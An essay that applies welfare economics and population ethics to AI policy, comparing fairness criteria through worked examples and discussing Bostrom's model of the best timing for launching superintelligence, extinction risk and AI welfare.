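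Dynan and colleagues suggest automatic triggers as a compromise, like the one RAND proposed for emergency spending. Congress could pass a law now that starts help for displaced workers if unemployment stays above a certain level, or that has the government buy shares if capital's share of income passes a threshold. This avoids paying for protection that turns out to be unnecessary, and it doesn't rely on a later legislature to act quickly.

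A trigger based on unemployment would miss people who had given up looking for work. In the fourth scenario, unemployment rises by two percentage points while labour force participation falls by four. A trigger for buying shares could come too late, since share prices may rise well before capital's share of income does, and the biggest gains would go to earlier owners, as under open investment. It makes more sense to use triggers for unemployment benefits, which cost the same per person whenever they begin, and to buy at least part of any public stake in advance.

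## Fairness between people across scenarios

Option B's score of 12 in the extreme scenario was a total for the whole country. It could mean that everyone lives comfortably, or that shareholders live in luxury while everyone else has barely enough to live on. A decision rule that uses only totals would treat these two outcomes alike. The invented example below has two groups of equal size, owners and workers, and two equally likely scenarios. AI mainly automates work in one scenario and mainly augments workers in the other. Each number is the welfare of a typical member of the group, and 0 means having barely enough to live on.

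| Policy | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| **P:** leave the gains where they fall | Owners 10, workers 0 | Owners 0, workers 10 |
| **Q:** bet on automation through a public fund | Owners 10, workers 10 | Owners 0, workers 0 |
| **R:** let owners take the gains either way | Owners 10, workers 0 | Owners 10, workers 0 |

Under P, the government does nothing. Owners gain if machines do the work, and workers gain if companies have to compete for their skills. Under Q, the government puts the country's savings into automation companies and pays everyone the same dividend, which is large if AI replaces workers and zero if it doesn't. Under R, companies sign workers to long contracts at fixed pay before anyone knows what AI will do, so owners collect the whole gain in both scenarios.

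The expected total is 10 under every policy. Ex ante fairness is fairness in people's prospects before anyone knows the scenario. By this standard, P and Q are fairer than R, because both groups can expect 5 under P and Q, while under R owners can expect 10 and workers nothing. Ex post fairness is fairness in what people actually get. If that means equality, Q is fairer than P and R, which always leave one group with everything and the other with nothing. P therefore ties with Q ex ante but ranks below it ex post, because it gives everyone an equal chance of a very unequal result.

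Many people care less about gaps than about how badly off the worst-off are. One way to give the worst-off priority is to add up the square roots of people's welfare. Going from 0 to 1 then adds 1 to the sum, while going from 9 to 10 adds only 0.16. If we apply this to expected amounts, P and Q each score √5 + √5 = 4.47, and R scores √10 + √0 = 3.16. If we apply it to outcomes and then average across scenarios, all three policies score 3.16, because P and R always yield √10, while Q yields 2√10 half the time and 0 otherwise. Q loses its advantage because, on this view, being equally poor doesn't make people's poverty any less bad.

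### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a planner who meets two plausible requirements has to ignore how welfare is distributed. The first is that she maximises the expected value of some measure of social welfare. The second is the ex ante Pareto principle, under which she should choose a policy if it gives every person better prospects than the alternative. She must then rank policies by a weighted sum of people's expected welfare. If she is also impartial, the weights are equal and P, Q and R tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the result holds only for a fixed population.

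Adding a fourth policy shows why the requirements are so restrictive. Under S, the gains go to the same people as under P, but the government then taxes the winners to pay the losers. Collecting the tax is costly, so everyone ends up with 4 in both scenarios. A planner who cares enough about the worse off will think 4 for everyone is better than 10 for one group and 0 for the other. She will then rank S above P in both scenarios, so if she maximises expected social welfare, she must choose S. But each group can expect 5 under P and only 4 under S, so under the Pareto principle she must choose P. She has to give up one of the requirements or some of her concern for the worse off.

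This assumes the welfare numbers already include people's attitudes to risk, so a self-interested person would accept any gamble that raises her expected welfare. If the numbers were dollars, many people would prefer a certain $4 to a 50% chance of $10, and there would be no conflict.

### Diamond's objection

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond argued that Harsanyi's planner overlooks fair chances. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) illustrates the objection with Ann and Bob, who both want a prize that only one can have. Tossing a coin for it has the same expected total as giving it to Ann, but seems fairer. P resembles the coin toss, and R resembles giving Ann the prize. Diamond would therefore keep the Pareto principle and drop the requirement to maximise expected social welfare.

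The main objection to this view is that it can recommend a policy that its supporters would consider worse in every scenario. Fleurbaey imagines a climate change that either helps high latitudes and harms low ones, or does the reverse. The inequality is terrible in both cases, yet if nobody's expected welfare falls, an ex ante egalitarian must call the change harmless. The same happens with P and S. The sum of square roots is higher for P when calculated from expected amounts (4.47 to 4.00), but higher for S once the scenario is known, whichever scenario it is (4.00 to 3.16).

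A defender of fair chances can answer that losing after a fair draw is a better outcome than losing without having had a chance. The philosopher John Broome proposed counting this difference as part of the outcome, and *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment* (Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2022) pursues a similar idea. A planner could then prefer P to R even after she knows the scenario. But to prefer P to S, she would have to think that having had a chance and lost makes up for a good deal of poverty.

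The appeal to fair chances is weaker for AI than for a coin toss. No random draw decides between automation and augmentation, and under deep uncertainty "equally likely" may only mean that people don't know which is more likely. If the owners who build the systems have good reason to expect automation, P gives workers a much worse chance than it appears to.

### The case for judging outcomes

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, defend the ex post view with a story about two children, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa treats them. One medicine leaves both with poor sight, a welfare of 0.8. The other leaves one child with perfect sight (1) and the other nearly blind (0.65), with an even chance of either child being the lucky one. Each child can expect 0.825 from the risky medicine, so a guardian who cared only about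 one of them would choose it. The argument against it is as follows:

1. If Teresa knew that Adam would be the lucky one, she should choose the equal medicine for Bill's sake, because helping the worse-off child matters more.
2. If she knew that Bill would be the lucky one, she should choose it for Adam's sake.
3. She therefore knows what she would choose if she had all the relevant information.
4. When people know this, they should make that choice now.

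A government choosing between P and S is in the same position. It knows that one group will lose under P but not which one, and it would choose S if it knew.

The most serious objection to ex post egalitarianism is that it can override what everyone prefers in advance. In 2009, a US task force advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties because it judged that each woman's expected harms slightly exceeded her expected benefits. An ex post egalitarian might still recommend screening for the sake of the women it would save from an early death, but every woman could object that it made her own prospects worse.

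Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that people prefer the gamble only because they don't know how it will turn out. They also argue that respecting people's autonomy means deferring to them only about choices they have a right to make, and the medicine belongs to Teresa, so the choice is hers. This second argument is less convincing when a government is choosing, because it spends its citizens' money and acts partly as their agent. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that an agent may have good reason to do what her clients prefer, but they think public officials also have a duty of distributive justice.

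Real agreement in advance may also be rarer than it looks. Suppose owners are 90% sure of automation and workers are 90% sure of augmentation. Both groups expect 9 from P, so both would prefer it even to a guaranteed 8 for everyone. Their expectations can't both be right, because P provides a total of only 10 in either scenario. Overriding this kind of agreement is much easier to justify than overriding an agreement between people who share the same well-founded probabilities.

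*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* raises another doubt, which is that the principle is not completely defined. Under P, "the workers" have prospects of 5, but "whichever group loses" has prospects of 0. On a strict reading, a policy is better for everyone in advance only if it is better however we describe the people. On that reading, P isn't better for everyone than S, and choosing S overrides nobody.

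### Fleurbaey's compromise

Applying priority to outcomes can also be paternalistic where there is no inequality to prevent. The square roots of outcomes favour S over Q, by 4.00 to 3.16. Yet both groups can expect more from Q, and under Q nobody ever ends up worse off than anyone else. Fleurbaey's solution is to find, for each scenario, the equal amount for everyone that would be as good as the actual distribution, and then take the expected value of these amounts. With square roots, the equal amount for n people is

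e = ((√u₁ + √u₂ + … + √uₙ) / n)²

where u₁ to uₙ are their welfare levels. For P, this is (√10 / 2)² = 2.5 in either scenario. For Q, it is 10 or 0, which averages 5.

| Policy | Expected total | Square roots of expected amounts | Square roots of outcomes | Fleurbaey's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | 10 | 4.47 | 3.16 | 2.5 |
| **Q** | 10 | 4.47 | 3.16 | 5 |
| **R** | 10 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 2.5 |
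| **S** | 8 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4 |

This measure follows people's own view of a risk that they all share, and it protects those who lose out when a risk benefits some people and harms others. It still ranks S above P, even though P is better for everyone in expectation, so it only partly answers the main objection.

Fleurbaey acknowledges that the measure also has a practical drawback, because its ranking can depend on people whom the choice doesn't affect. If we add a third group of equal size whose members had a welfare of 9 and died long ago, Q scores 5.33 and S scores 5.44, so including them reverses the ranking. A government could count only people whom its policy might affect, but that would make the measure less consistent.

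For most AI policies, it matters whether people share the risk. Expected value is a reasonable guide to a public fund that pays everyone the same dividend, but average prospects are a poor way to judge a policy that will enrich one group and ruin another, even when nobody knows yet which group will be ruined.

### People who exist on only one path

The owners and workers in this case are the same people in every scenario, but over a century the scenarios would contain different people. Who is born depends on who has children together and exactly when. A scenario that changes people's jobs, cities and working hours will change both, and after a few generations almost nobody alive in one scenario would have existed in another.

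The philosopher Derek Parfit described the resulting puzzle in *The Further Future*. A community adopts a risky energy policy that raises living standards for two centuries and then causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands of people. Those victims would never have been born under the safe policy. If their lives were worth living, the risky policy was not worse for them. This is the non-identity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces it to three intuitions, which are roughly these:

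- An act is wrong only if it makes things worse for someone.
- Causing someone to exist with a life worth living doesn't make things worse for her if she couldn't have had a better life.
- It is wrong to choose the risky policy.

The scenarios can't all come true, and different people would be born under each. In a scenario where a few families own everything, a woman born in 2095 might have a decent but powerless life. She can't say that a fairer scenario would have been better for her, because she would not have existed in it. This non-identity problem weakens her objection to the scenario, but not her claim to a share of the wealth it produced, because the families of her own time could still share it with her.

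One answer is to give up the first intuition and compare how well people live on each path, whoever they are. Parfit (2017), in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, keeps the idea of benefits to particular people but widens it, so that being brought into existence with a good life can benefit someone even though never existing would not have been worse for her. He would weigh both the total of such benefits and the size of each person's benefit. If only the total counted, a huge population with lives barely worth living could count as better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

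This matters little for a retraining scheme, which mostly affects people who are already alive, but a great deal for decisions that could determine whether future generations exist.

### When to build superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people alive today should want AI far more capable than humans, if they care only about the length and quality of their own lives. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, if it goes well, could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If launching it now has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

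(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since without superintelligence everyone alive today will die of something else.

Waiting makes sense if safety research reduces the risk quickly enough. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today, r the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ the present yearly death rate (1/40) and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The delay that maximises life expectancy is

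t = (1/r) × ln(p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

or zero if this is negative. With an initial risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

In the middle row, another year of research by then would reduce the risk by about two percentage points, while about 2% of people would die waiting for a launch that would probably have saved them. Waiting achieves too little when progress is very slow, and the work is soon done if progress is very fast.

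Bostrom also considers discounting future years, diminishing returns to a longer life, and safety tests. He often finds that the best plan is to reach AGI quickly, then pause for a few months or years before releasing it, because researchers can learn the most from the actual system. He does not present this as a policy recommendation, and he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

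The best launch date differs between people. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, someone who expects to live 10 more years should want a delay of about four months, while someone who expects 60 more should want almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, so giving priority to the worse off shortens the delay. He rejects the opposing view that a life is "full" at about 70 and further years add little, because the extra years would be healthy.

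For poor people, this argument depends on whether they could get the treatment. Someone with only a 1% chance of getting it can expect about 54 years of life after a successful launch (0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40), so she should accept a risk of at most 25%. Someone with no chance of getting it should accept no risk, unless superintelligence improves her life in other ways. Bostrom's paper sets aside most questions about who would get the benefits.

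The 97% figure also doesn't distinguish between shared and unshared risks. Bostrom says in a footnote that x can more generally stand for the expected fraction of people who die. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of people at random and give the rest 1,400 years would then satisfy the inequality, because everyone's life expectancy would rise from 40 to 42 years. This launch resembles P on a much larger scale, whereas one that either saves everyone or kills everyone resembles Q. If welfare is years of life, Fleurbaey's measure with square roots allows a shared risk of up to 97% but rules out a launch certain to kill more than 83% of people. Killing even 83% would be appalling, which suggests that the main objection to such a launch is that it kills people, an objection that no formula for distributing years of life includes.

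### Counting future generations

The calculation leaves out everyone not yet born. Suppose that extinction would prevent a thousand times as many lives as there are people today, and that each counts as much as one of ours. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is then worth 80 billion lives, as many as would be lost in about 1,300 years of delay at 60 million deaths a year. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays could be justified on this view.

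Even so, someone who counts future generations equally shouldn't wait forever, because other disasters could end humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs that danger against the danger of launching, and finds that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Suppose other disasters have a 0.1% chance each year of ending humanity, and that the risk from superintelligence starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Humanity's chance of survival is then highest if the launch waits about 38 years, until the risk is just under 1%. On the same assumptions, people who care only about their own life expectancy should launch after 9.4 years, almost three decades earlier, at a risk of 19%.

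In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom ignores future generations, what living people want, and their consent. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for a thousand-year life, and that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of humanity. He gives no survey evidence for the first claim, but calculating people's interests can't replace asking them.

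In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, critics added that living people care about their children and about humanity's survival. Bostrom replied that he doesn't claim the paper's standpoint is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible view. He also thinks governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to counting all possible future people equally. He may be right about governments, but that doesn't justify what they do. The critics' point is stronger, because a person can reject a 19% risk of extinction for the sake of what she values, without any theory about the unborn.

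### AI systems as possible beneficiaries

All of this assumes that only humans count. If some future AI systems can feel pleasure or suffer, they belong in the evaluation grid too, and they could greatly outnumber people. Nobody knows whether such systems will exist, and Bostrom deliberately leaves them out of his paper on timing.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that if AI systems replaced humanity, this would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but would not necessarily eliminate the vast number of future lives whose loss makes extinction seem so much worse. The argument works only if the AI systems' lives would be good and would matter as much as human ones. If the systems felt nothing, replacing humanity with them would be as great a loss as leaving the planet empty.

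Even if AI systems can have welfare, it is unclear how to measure it. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, asked what share of digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would come from minds with over 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human. The median answer was 7.5%, the mean was 23.1% and the most common answer was 0%. Some respondents doubted that "1,000 times the welfare capacity" means anything. Until there are better answers, an evaluator can give AI systems their own entry in each cell and check whether her choice changes when she counts that entry.
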